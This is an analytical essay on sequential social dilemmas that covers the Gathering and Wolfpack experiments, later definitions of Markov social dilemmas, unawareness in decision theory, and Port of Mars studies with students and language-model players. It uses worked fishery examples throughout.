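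For the payoff tables, policies trained where apples were plentiful and removals short served as cooperators, and policies trained where apples were scarce and removals long served as defectors. Some versions of the game were not dilemmas, but most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arises because an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival loses its chance to collect alone. When both fire, they tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

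In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The experimenters varied the capture radius and the size of the group reward relative to the lone reward. They measured cooperation as the average number of wolves present at a capture, between one and two, and it rose with both. Some agents learned to cooperate by finding each other first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

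### The harder behaviour to learn

Leibo and colleagues then compared two sizes of neural network, which they interpreted as a difference in cognitive capacity. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that the larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering this is defection, because an aggressive agent has to aim at a moving target, while a peaceful one can collect apples and almost ignore its rival. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because a cooperative wolf has to coordinate with its partner as well as attend to the prey, while a lone wolf needs to attend only to the prey.

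Something similar could happen in a harbour, where skilful crews might overfish more if overfishing requires evading inspectors, but cooperate more if cooperation requires hauling a large net with another boat. Training the crews would then harm the fish in the first case and help them in the second, and the harbour master could not tell from R, P, S and T alone which case applied.

Each agent learned from a store of recent experience, and in both games a larger store led to less defection. In Gathering, the extra experience helped an agent dodge more than it helped it aim, and in Wolfpack it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

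### Patience with the opposite effect

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more. This seems to contradict the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which patience makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Gathering differs from the repeated bay in when defection is rewarded. Overfishing in the bay brings an immediate reward and later punishment, so a patient crew has more reason to hold back. The reward for firing the beam in Gathering comes only later, as apples that the rival is not there to take. An apple fifty steps away is worth 0.61 of an apple now at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.005 at 0.9, so only a patient agent has reason to defect. Even patient agents did not fire when apples regrew faster than one agent could collect them, because removing the rival gained them nothing. The later games Clean Up and Harvest have the opposite timing from Gathering.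 *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes selfish acts in them as bringing immediate rewards, while the harm to the group develops over a longer period.

The 2017 agents also could not carry out a threat. Grim trigger requires a player to remember whether the other has ever defected, but these agents chose their actions from the current view alone. Garrido-Merchán shows that players without memory can sustain only mutual defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however patient they are, while one bit of memory can be enough for cooperation. In Gathering, the current view gives some information about the past, because a missing rival must have been hit, but it does not show who fired first.

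Patience does help learning agents in some games that are closer to the standard table. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) examined a Prisoner's Dilemma with two states. From one starting pattern of behaviour, simple Q-learners with a discount factor above a critical value reached a high-reward arrangement in which one player cooperates in the first state and the other in the second. Below that value, they always defected. When they started by acting at random, they did not come close to the high-reward arrangement at any discount factor. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents played a repeated game in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. With most of the models, cooperation increased as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99.

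The 2017 result therefore does not contradict the folk theorem. The theorem concerns players who can respond to the past, and it does not predict what agents with no memory will learn. But the result counts against the looser idea that patience is good for cooperation in general. Leibo and colleagues suggested the delayed reward as a likely explanation for Gathering but gave none for Wolfpack, so the effect there is harder to interpret.

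### Weak points in the argument

In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues say their main result is that the empirical payoff matrices of both Gathering and Wolfpack are Prisoner's Dilemmas. A modeller who used only matrices would then draw nearly the same conclusions about both games. But their results for Wolfpack also included matrices that were Chicken or Stag Hunt games. Where a version of Wolfpack is a Stag Hunt, a modeller with only the matrix would already predict that trust can solve the problem, and would not predict this for Gathering. The comparison of network sizes covered a range of group bonuses and did not single out the versions of Wolfpack whose matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

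In laboratory experiments, people cooperated much more in some repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas than in others, and a matrix modeller could have predicted much of the difference from the payoffs and the discount factor. So the fact that the payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack are of the same type doesn't mean that conclusions about the two games would "necessarily be quite similar". A narrower argument still holds, which is that none of the four payoffs measures how hard a behaviour is to learn.

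Choosing the policy sets is a separate difficulty. Cooperation comes in degrees, so someone has to set two cut-offs for aggression. Policies below the lower one count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. This brings back the two-way split criticized under the third omission, and the same Markov game may be a dilemma with one pair of sets but not with another. Counting shots could also make an agent that fired only in retaliation look aggressive, although it was doing what tit-for-tat does. And a policy trained among plentiful apples may forage badly when apples are scarce, in which case the table would understate what cooperation can yield under scarcity.

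Whether peaceful play is easy in Gathering depends on the kind of peaceful play. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs for a ten-agent version of the game and revise them after receiving the scores. With a simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired, the whole group collected 1.29 apples per step. With the best programs, it collected 4.59. In the code that Gallego inspected, the successful approach was to divide the map into territories without any aggression, which takes much more coordination than leaving rivals alone. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that the most efficient cooperation might require agents to avoid heading for the same apple.

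Gallego's experiment shows how productive cooperation can be, but not whether self-interested agents would choose it. All ten agents ran the same program, so none could switch to another to gain at the others' expense. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, likewise describes the cooperation in its own results as the product of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested players.

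The 2017 results also rest on a single learning algorithm, used by two agents that did not reason about each other's learning. Other algorithms can behave very differently in the same game. In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learners were the least likely to cooperate, learners using the related SARSA method were more likely to, and actor-critic learners cooperated with probability 1. Garrido-Merchán concludes from repeated games that a reported cooperation rate reflects the combination of algorithm, memory and discount factor, so comparing two experiments that differ in memory does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Leibo and colleagues suggested that their agents model only the part of cooperation that arises from habit, not from deliberation.

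### A table with a cost of learning

Leibo and colleagues accept that the simpler model would be better if the longer game led to the same conclusions as the table. They argue that it does not, because changing the payoffs in a table cannot account for one behaviour being harder to learn than another. A defender of the simpler model could try to account for this by lowering the payoff for the harder behaviour.

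The two boats from the first bay have payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for R, S, T and P. If the difficulty of defecting lowers every payoff for defecting by k, then defecting earns 1 − k more than cooperating, whatever the other boat does. Both crews cooperate if k is above 1 and defect if it is below 1. A more capable crew has a lower k, so it defects more, as agents with larger networks did in Gathering.

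Wolfpack can be modelled as a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, with k subtracted from a player's payoff for cooperating. A player who believes the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p − k from cooperating and 1 + 2p from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above (1 + k)/2. This threshold is one half when k is 0 and three quarters when k is 0.5. When k is 1 or more, cooperating is never better. A larger network again lowers k, but here this leads to more cooperation.

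So a table with one extra number can reproduce both results, and researchers already use models of this kind. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) adds a cost of deliberation to a Prisoner's Dilemma that is sometimes played once and sometimes repeated. An agent must bear this cost to find out which of the two it faces. In a laboratory experiment, Gallo, Lee and colleagues (*Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks*, 2023) had people play a game in which players who defected could lose relationships across a network. Among the networks where cooperation was an equilibrium, players cooperated more when it was easy to work out what a defection would lead to.

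Learning can be difficult even without a video game. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 simple Q-learners on a grid, where each played an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours and could see how many of them had cooperated. A learner with more neighbours has more situations to learn a response to. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. With twelve, the learners kept switching between cooperating and defecting and never settled on a stable policy.

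The weakness of the added cost is that the modeller has to know beforehand which behaviour it applies to and how large it is. In these examples, k is on defecting in one game and on cooperating in the other only because the 2017 experiments had already shown which was harder. The cost may also depend on the partner, since it is difficult to learn to hunt together with a wolf that always hunts alone. A modeller could set a separate cost for each of the four cells, but the model would then have as many adjustable numbers as payoffs. A table with a cost of learning summarises well what happens in a longer game, but to predict it, someone first has to play that game or find another way to measure how hard each behaviour is.

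### The definition in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the term "sequential social dilemma" both more loosely and more strictly than in 2017. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) defines it as a partially observable Markov game with many players, without requiring any conflict between individual and group. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) keeps the four inequalities but uses a Markov game whose state changes regardless of what the players do. The state works like traffic lights in a game of Chicken, signalling each driver to stop or go, and Puelma Touzel studies when obeying it is rational. The model includes partial observation, but the players' actions have none of the lasting consequences that make a fishery difficult.

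The strictest versions deal with larger groups. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of nine test games for learning agents, replace the two-by-two table with two curves, which show what a cooperator and a defector each earn as the number of cooperators among the other players rises. Dawes compared the same two quantities in his many-player inequalities, but he required defectors to earn more at every point. In *SocialJax*, it is enough that they earn more either when few others cooperate, which is fear, or when many do, which is greed. Everyone must still do better under full cooperation than under full defection, and a member of a fully cooperating group must do better than a lone cooperator among defectors. *SocialJax* drops the old third inequality, which ruled out taking turns at exploiting each other.

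Payoffs may also differ between players. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) applies the four inequalities to each agent separately. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. Both prisoners face the same temptation, but the one with the record serves five years even after successfully betraying the other, who serves three. Some training methods encourage cooperation by penalising unequal rewards. These would treat such a gap as unfair and could push a cooperating agent towards defection. The paper instead rescales each agent's reward between its own worst and best results, which makes the two prisoners' payoff tables identical.

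*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a social dilemma by three conditions. The group's total reward must rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. Each agent must sometimes gain by defecting, and all must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The first condition excludes some games that the 2017 inequalities admit. In one Stag Hunt, for example, a crew that goes line-fishing always earns 1, a crew that turns up alone to haul the net earns 0, and two crews at the net earn 4 each. If both crews are line-fishing and one switches to the net, the group's total falls from 2 to 1.

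They also avoid the cut-offs by counting agents as fully cooperative if their total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the group's total. They then look for the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while selfish training still leads to that result. For the two boats, the answer follows from the table. If each crew keeps a share s of its profit and gives the rest to the other, a crew facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. A crew facing a defector earns 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if s is below three quarters, so the crews can solve their dilemma by exchanging slightly more than a quarter of their profits.

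In longer games, Willis and colleagues had to estimate this share by training agents, using networks with memory and a different algorithm from the 2017 study. One of their games was an orchard in which a patch that agents strip bare never regrows. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept good results. With five to seven, the agents stripped the patches and everyone lost. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller part of the damage. This is Hardin's argument about the pasture, applied to a game where the damage accumulates step by step.

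*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a Markov game as a social dilemma when its "price of anarchy" is above 1. The price of anarchy is normally the highest total payoff the players could reach divided by the total at their worst equilibrium. For one season in the bay, that is 6 divided by 2, or 3. With this definition, researchers don't have to choose a set of policies that count as cooperative, but they do have to find the equilibria of a long game. That is difficult when players' interests only partly conflict, which was one reason Leibo and colleagues turned to learning agents.

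*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the many-player definition to games whose rules the players, current language models, have to discover. In one game, five agents must clean a river before apples will grow. In the other, they share an orchard that regrows only while some apples remain. In teams of five copies of the same model, fewer agents cleaned the river over repeated trials for nearly every model, and every team eventually emptied the orchard. When five different models played the river game together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and the team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. In the orchard, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped holding back once the others had stripped the trees, and the apples ran out as fast as they did in teams of less restrained models. Although both games meet the definition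 of a dilemma, a single cooperator could keep the river clean at its own expense but could not save the orchard.

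## The view that real dilemmas contain surprises nobody listed in advance

The agents in Gathering saw only part of the map, but the rules never changed, and long training gave them time to meet nearly everything the game could produce. A fishing crew, however, may next year face something no crew has ever seen. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) repeat the objection from the 2017 study, which Leibo led, that matrix games leave out time and partial information. They add that these games also leave out "true uncertainty".

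Experimenters usually confront players with risk, such as a storm with known odds, or ambiguity, such as a storm with unknown odds. Some experimenters hide the point at which a stock collapses. In all these designs, the players know what kind of thing can go wrong. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, argue that climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic are different because people have to act together while events nobody described beforehand keep occurring.

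### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage saw in 1954 that a theory of choice may need a complete list of possibilities. In his theory, a person whose choices are consistent with one another behaves as if they gave every possible state of the world a probability and then chose the option with the highest average value. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world, as the game theorist Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, but many economists now treat it as the rational way to make any decision.

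Savage used two proverbs to explain the difference between small and large worlds, as Binmore (2007) recounts in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them.

Planning for every possible surprise takes work even in a simple fishery. Suppose a crew thinks a warm spring is as likely as a cold one. It expects a poor season with probability 0.6 after a warm spring and 0.2 after a cold one, but puts the overall probability at 0.3. These beliefs are inconsistent, because half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2 is 0.4, so the crew has to change one of them. In Binmore's reading of Savage, people arrive at their probabilities by imagining every piece of news that could reach them, asking what they would believe after hearing it, and adjusting the answers until they agree. Bayes' rule,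 the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then only saves them from having to remember all the answers.

Nobody can list in advance an event they cannot imagine. If a disease that no one has seen before kills half the cod, the crew has to revise its list of possible states, and Bayes' rule does not specify how. Binmore proposes a partial answer. The crew had given a poor season a probability of 0.4, and a season ruined by disease is one kind of poor season, so the probability of another such season lies between 0 and 0.4 under the old beliefs. The crew can use an average of these two limits, which is 0.2 if it weights them equally. But it can only make this estimate once the disease has appeared.

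Binmore also limits the scope of this argument. He notes that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition", since its rules list the moves and the payoffs. The distinction between small and large worlds therefore casts doubt on a modeller's initial decision to treat a particular fishery as a game with two actions and four known payoffs, not on game theory itself.

### What incomplete information leaves out

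The economist John Harsanyi devised the standard way to model players who do not know everything about their game. Suppose neither crew knows whether cod breed quickly or slowly. The modeller adds an opening move in which chance selects "quick" with probability 0.7 or "slow" with probability 0.3, and each crew may see part of the result. Not knowing the rules of the fishery then becomes an ordinary risk inside a larger game whose rules everyone knows.

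Modelling incomplete information as a random move by nature works only if everyone knows which moves nature could make. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, note that all such techniques assume players are at least aware of every possible move. Their example can be adapted to the bay. The first crew can stay in harbour, which earns each crew 1, or sail to a distant bank. If it sails, the second crew can seize the catch, which gives the first crew 0 and the second 2, or use a new kind of net, which gives the first crew 2 and the second 3. The second crew would choose the net, so in equilibrium the first crew sails. But a first crew that has never heard of the net expects to earn 0 by sailing, so it stays in harbour. The equilibrium predicts the wrong behaviour because it assumes both crews know the same moves.

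The economist Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. A crew that lacks information wonders whether the cod are sick. A crew that lacks the conception has never had the thought. Schipper sets out a short proof that the standard models cannot represent the second crew at all. Such models start with a set S of states, each a full description of how the world might be, and treat an event E as a set of states. Let K(E) be the states in which the crew knows that E has happened, U(E) the states in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ mean "not". Four assumptions seem reasonable:

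- The crew knows whatever is true in every state.
- If it is unaware of E, it does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- It never knows that it is unaware of some particular E.
- If it is unaware of E, it is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Now suppose the crew is unaware of the disease. It is then also unaware of this gap in its thinking, so it does not know that it does not know about the gap. But nobody ever knows about a gap of this kind, so "the crew does not know about the gap" is true in every state. The crew knows whatever is true in every state, and so it does know that it does not know about the gap, which is a contradiction. In symbols,

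U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

In a standard model, then, nobody can be unaware of anything. A modeller could include the disease in the game and have the crew give it a probability of zero, and the crew would behave much as if it had never thought of disease. But Bayes' rule is undefined after an event with a probability of zero, so the model could not predict what the crew does once the fish start dying.

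Halpern and Rêgo address this by describing the game several times, once as the modeller sees it and once for each version that some player believes to be the true game. Each player then has a strategy for every version they might believe in. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such a game always has an equilibrium by converting it into a standard game in which everyone is aware of every move. The game can therefore still be written as a matrix, but only by a modeller who already knows about the disease. A harbour master who writes down the game beforehand is as unaware of the disease as the crews are.

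People can also suspect that their list is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo model this with a "virtual" move that stands for "something else happens", and the player roughly guesses its consequences. One side in a war may offer peace because it believes the enemy has a new weapon, though it cannot imagine what the weapon is. A crew might keep a year's income in the bank for the same kind of reason. Janssen and his collaborators built their game around this state of mind. Slumbers and colleagues describe the game as one of incomplete information "in the game-theoretic sense", but this understates the players' uncertainty, because in Harsanyi's method they would know which events were possible.

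### Port of Mars

A team of artists, game designers and scientists at Arizona State University developed Port of Mars, first as a card game and later as a web game. Five players live in the first long-term settlement on Mars. A single number, called System Health in the web version and Upkeep in the card version, represents the condition of their air, water, power and shelter. It starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round, and if it reaches zero, everybody dies and nobody wins.

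Each player gets ten time blocks a round. A block spent on System Health raises it by one point. Players can also spend blocks on influence cards, which come in five kinds. For each player, one kind takes two blocks, two kinds take three each, and the other two are available only by trading. Players can exchange the right combination of influence cards for an accomplishment, which is worth points, and if the settlement survives, the player with the most points wins. Players choose in secret how to spend their blocks but can talk throughout the game, in person in the card version and by group chat online. They do not know how many rounds they will play.

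To keep health steady before any events, the group has to put in 25 of its 50 blocks, or five each. If some players give nothing, the others have to make up the difference.

| Players who give nothing | Blocks each of the others must give |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 12.5, more than they have |

A player who gives nothing while the other four contribute the blocks needed has ten blocks left to spend on winning, while each of the others has 3.75. If everyone gives nothing, wear alone destroys the settlement in four rounds. Slumbers and colleagues classify the game as a sequential social dilemma. Since only the top scorer wins, it is also more competitive than an ordinary public goods game, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

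The surprises come from a deck of event cards that the players have not seen. They normally draw one card a round, but they draw two when the settlement's health is below 65 and three when it is below 35, so a neglected settlement faces more events. A crop failure removes 20 points of health. Restoring them in the same round would take nine blocks from each of the five players, and if one gave nothing, the other four could not make up the difference. Another card doubles the number of blocks needed for repairs, so keeping health steady takes every block the group has. Some events are harmless or helpful. Each player's own deck also contains two accomplishments that require no influence but damage the settlement. Players called them "dirty" cards in the card game and "screw cards" online.

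Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao (2020), in *Keeping Up Shared Infrastructure on a Port of Mars*, simulated the game because it was too complex for them to calculate its equilibria. Their simulated groups repaired the settlement up to a fixed target each round. Keeping the risk of collapse below 50% required a target of at least 50 without dirty cards and at least 70 with them. Groups that drew harmful events by chance scored far fewer points than luckier groups with the same strategy.

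### Two experiments with students

In February and March 2019, Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao had 19 groups of five undergraduates play the card version for nine rounds. Each student received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer in each group won a water bottle. Eighteen of the 19 settlements survived. Most groups agreed to stay above 65, and in 54% of rounds after the second, health was at least 90, enough to still be at 65 after that round's wear. The players did not know what the events were but assumed they would be bad, and only one group deliberately let health drop below 65 to see what would happen. The winners tended to use dirty cards and contribute less than the others, and their groups often named them as leaders.

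This may not show that fear of the unknown makes people cooperate, because the players could talk, which already raises cooperation in simpler games. They also knew from the rules exactly where the danger lines were, and they could see that two cards were worse than one without imagining a specific event such as a solar flare.

The 2024 online study had a far lower survival rate. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues recruited undergraduates from the same university for a tournament with a $1,000 prize. Of 41 first-round games, 15 survived and 26 collapsed. The researchers excluded eight games in which a bot had replaced at least one missing player. Of the 33 they analysed, 11 had survived.

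The researchers expected surviving groups to be more cautious, more patient and more concerned about the future, but found none of these differences. Surviving groups did differ in social value orientation, a measure of how much weight people give to others' payoffs relative to their own. It is expressed as an angle, with 22 to 57 degrees counting as prosocial and lower values as individualistic or competitive. Players in surviving groups averaged 32.6 degrees, and players in the other groups averaged 29.1. Surviving groups also wrote 10.5% more in the chat per round, and 32.2% more in rounds with damaging events, although their messages were no more positive in tone. In surviving groups, the winner was usually more self-interested than the other players.

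The difference in social value orientation is statistically significant but small. In the researchers' regression, each extra degree is associated with 0.017 more blocks given per round. The gap of 3.5 degrees would then correspond to about 0.06 blocks per player, or 0.3 points of health for the whole group, in a game that takes away 25 points a round. The significance test also treated the 165 players as separate cases, although they played in 33 groups and members of a group shared the same outcome. Chat may save a settlement, but people may also chat more when they think the settlement is worth saving, so the direction of cause is unclear.

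How groups responded to damage may be more informative. In groups that survived, each player contributed 0.077 more blocks for every point of health lost to an event. After a crop failure, which removes 20 points, that is about 1.5 extra blocks each, enough to restore nearly 8 points. Groups that collapsed showed no reliable response, and 15 of the 26 never made up a round's losses. But survival is a rough measure of how well a group copes with surprises, because eight of the 15 surviving groups never drew a major damaging event.

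The two studies used nearly the same rules, but 95% of the groups survived in one and 37% in the other. Both included unlisted events, so those events cannot explain the difference. The card players sat at a table with three experimenters who answered questions, while the online players typed to strangers and competed for a place in the next round of a tournament. Any of these differences could have changed how much people cooperated.

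Neither experiment can show how unknown unknowns affect cooperation, because neither had a control group that played without them. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the number of cards on which nothing happens. That would show how groups cope with more or fewer events, but not whether it matters that the events are unknown. A more direct test would vary only what groups learn about the deck beforehand. Some would read every card and its frequency, some would read only the cards, and some would be told nothing, so they would face risk, ambiguity and unknown unknowns respectively. All the players so far have also been students at one American university, and nobody has shown that they respond to surprises in a game set on Mars as a fishing town responds to surprises at sea.

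### How long a surprise lasts

A surprise is an unknown unknown only if the player has never thought of the card that causes it. A new order of familiar cards is not enough. Janssen and colleagues write that the event cards can appear in millions of possible sequences, so every game is unique. An ordinary pack of 52 cards has far more possible orders, and no card in it surprises anyone who has played before.

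The surprises do not last long. If the deck held 20 different cards and a group drew eight per game, a player would have seen 8 of them after one game, about 13 after two and about 18 after five. At first the player does not know what can happen. After seeing most of the cards, they face ambiguity, because they know what can happen but not how often. They can turn this into risk by counting cards. The game has then gone from what Savage called a large world to a small one, and the designers can make it large again only by writing new cards. The 2024 study avoided the problem by analysing only first-round games, in which everyone was new. This limits what researchers can learn from the game, since they can use each person only once and already found it hard to recruit enough people.

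Even a first-time player of Port of Mars knows more about what is coming than people did before a pandemic. Under the rules, an event occurs every round, and it can only affect a few familiar things, such as health, time blocks or cards. A high level of health therefore protects against almost everything in the deck. A fishing crew can build up savings in the same way, but savings may not help with a real surprise. The game is a good test of whether groups keep a reserve against dangers they cannot name, but it is less informative about dangers that would make the reserve worthless.

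### Language models as settlers

A computer player can start each game with no memory of the deck, which could avoid both problems. Slumbers and colleagues had a language model, gemini-1.5-flash-002, play all five roles for nine rounds without telling it how long the game would last. They chose Port of Mars partly because little had been written about it, so the model was unlikely to have learned strategies for it in training. In the main experiment, the prompts gave the five players social value orientations of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, from competitive to altruistic.

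The settlement survived in 81% of games with a planning discussion each round and in 71% without one. The most competitive player spent about 3 blocks a round on health and averaged 10 points, while the most altruistic spent about 7 and averaged 4. When the researchers added a leader, survival averaged about 83% if everyone knew who the leader was, and about 67% if only the leader knew or if everyone but the leader did. Competitive leaders often urged the others to look after the settlement and then contributed very little themselves.

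The model's 81% survival rate lies between the human rates of 37% online and 95% at the table, so it is weak evidence of how human the model's behaviour is. Slumbers and colleagues made a closer comparison with the 2020 pilot, in which a survey had sorted players by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual achievement or community. They gave the model descriptions of these four outlooks and compared its results with the pilot's.

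| Outlook | Dirty cards used when available: people | Model | Blocks spent on health: people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

The model's order for dirty cards matches the human one, though the human figures rest on as few as eight people in a group, and the top two are almost equal. The figures for health do not match. People with different outlooks gave about the same, while the model's communitarians gave about twice as much as its individualists. The model's communitarians also won far fewer points than the human results suggest. Slumbers and colleagues call their work a partial validation. They ran two of the four checks they consider necessary, because they lacked the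 human data for the others.

The simulation's setup raises further doubts. The model wrote the whole planning discussion in a single call, with the personalities of all five players in view, so one author was writing dialogue for five characters. The prompts also included sample answers that connected personality to behaviour. In one, a player reasons from an "ambitious nature and focus on individual success" to accepting damage to the settlement. A model that then plays a selfish character selfishly may only be following the example. And if the comparison of 81% with 71% rests on 50 games each, as in the leadership tests, the gap could easily be due to chance.

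Many simulations of this kind have similar problems. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people, checked, among other things, whether models could identify the experiment from its instructions. Six recent models did so 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. For studies of public goods and shared resources, the rate was about 90%. A model that recognises the experiment may repeat the textbook result instead of responding to the situation. When the auditors reran five well-known simulations under stricter rules, the group behaviour originally reported often disappeared or reversed.

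Using an obscure game makes it less likely that a model has encountered the surprises before, but this protection weakens over time. The researchers published the list of event cards with the 2020 paper, so the list may be in a newer model's training data. If it is, none of the events would be new to that model, even in its first game.

The closest test of newer models uses a simpler game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds toward a joint target of 120. If the group misses the target, its members lose everything they have kept with probability p. Players who meet the target with equal contributions keep 20 each, while players who contribute nothing keep 40(1 − p) each on average. Contributing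 is therefore worthwhile for the group as a whole only when p is above one half.

Four of the five models gave roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and a contribution could not help anybody. Several could correctly identify the better-paying choice at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. When told to care only about their own payoff, most gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving the equal share at high risk.

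Slumbers and colleagues suggested that their 81% might reflect a cooperative tendency that the personality prompts could not fully override. Huynh and colleagues' results make this more plausible, although they come from different models. Five settlers who each gave eight blocks a round out of habit would add 15 points more each round than wear takes away, and could survive many events without responding to any of them. A rerun of Port of Mars with current models would therefore need to show not only a high survival rate but also that the models give more after a crop failure than after a quiet round, as the surviving student groups did, and less when the settlement no longer needs it.

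## Does repeating a matrix game already capture time?

Damage in Port of Mars carries over from one round to the next, so a group that neglects its settlement faces a harder game later. A repeated matrix game has no such carry-over. It does capture one effect of time, because a player who defects today may be punished with defection tomorrow. But it does not capture how players change the stock they share, or harm that may take years to appear. The first bay, with its payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, is simple enough to show how much these differences matter.

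### Punishment, collapse and delay

When the bay never changes, only the other crew's reaction can stop a crew from overfishing, and restraint can last if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. Now suppose the other crew never reacts, but one season of overfishing destroys the stock. A crew that overfishes earns 4 once and nothing afterwards. Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

so δ must be at least 1/4. Collapse deters a little better than punishment because it leaves the crew with 0 a season, and permanent overfishing by both boats still leaves it with 1.

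Collapse also makes restraint less risky. At a discount factor of 0.5, two restrained crews earn 6 each over the whole game. A crew that overfishes alone earns 4, the crew it exploits earns 0, and two overfishing crews earn 1 each. If a crew thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint earns 6p on average and overfishing earns 1 + 3p, so restraint is better when p is above one third, compared with one half in the unchanging bay.

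Few fisheries collapse that quickly. Suppose instead that the first season of overfishing starts a decline that nothing can reverse, but catches stay normal for k seasons before the fish disappear. If the other crew doesn't notice, the overfishing crew takes 4 in each of those seasons. Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ), or

δᵏ ≥ 1/4.

If the other crew notices at once and overfishes in return, the condition becomes 3δ + δᵏ ≥ 1. The table shows the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint in each case.

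| Seasons before collapse (k) | Nobody notices | The other crew notices and retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The repeated matrix game gives almost the right answer if the other crew can see that a crew is overfishing, however slowly the fish decline, but it is far too optimistic if the overfishing is hidden. A crew with a discount factor of 0.8 would hold back under threat of retaliation, but would overfish if the only penalty were a collapse ten seasons away.

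### Payoffs that depend on the last round

Retaliation and damage to the stock can also reinforce each other. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018) studied two players who move between a good state and a poor one, each a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2 in the good state or 1.2 in the poor one. The players are in the good state only if both cooperated in the round before.

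Suppose both players follow win-stay, lose-shift, a rule under which each cooperates if both made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In the good state they earn 1 each per round. A player who defects once earns 2 in that round. The players' moves now differ, so both defect in the next round and earn nothing. In the third round they cooperate again, but in the poor state, where each earns 0.2. After that they return to the good state. The defector earns 2.2 over the three rounds, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

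If the state were always good, the same defection would earn 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the same as cooperating. If it were always poor, defecting would earn 1.4 and cooperating 0.6. So defecting earns less than cooperating only in the changing game. With a cost of c and benefits of b₁ and b₂ in the good and poor states, the rule is stable in the changing game when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In a fixed game with benefit b, it is stable when b ≥ 2c.

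Hilbe and colleagues then simulated populations whose members tried out strategies and copied successful ones. Cooperation spread to nearly everyone in the changing game but not in either fixed game. They also compared all eight ways in which the number of cooperators could determine the next state with certainty. In six, players spent more time in the good state, but they cooperated in only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the good state and mutual defection to the poor one.

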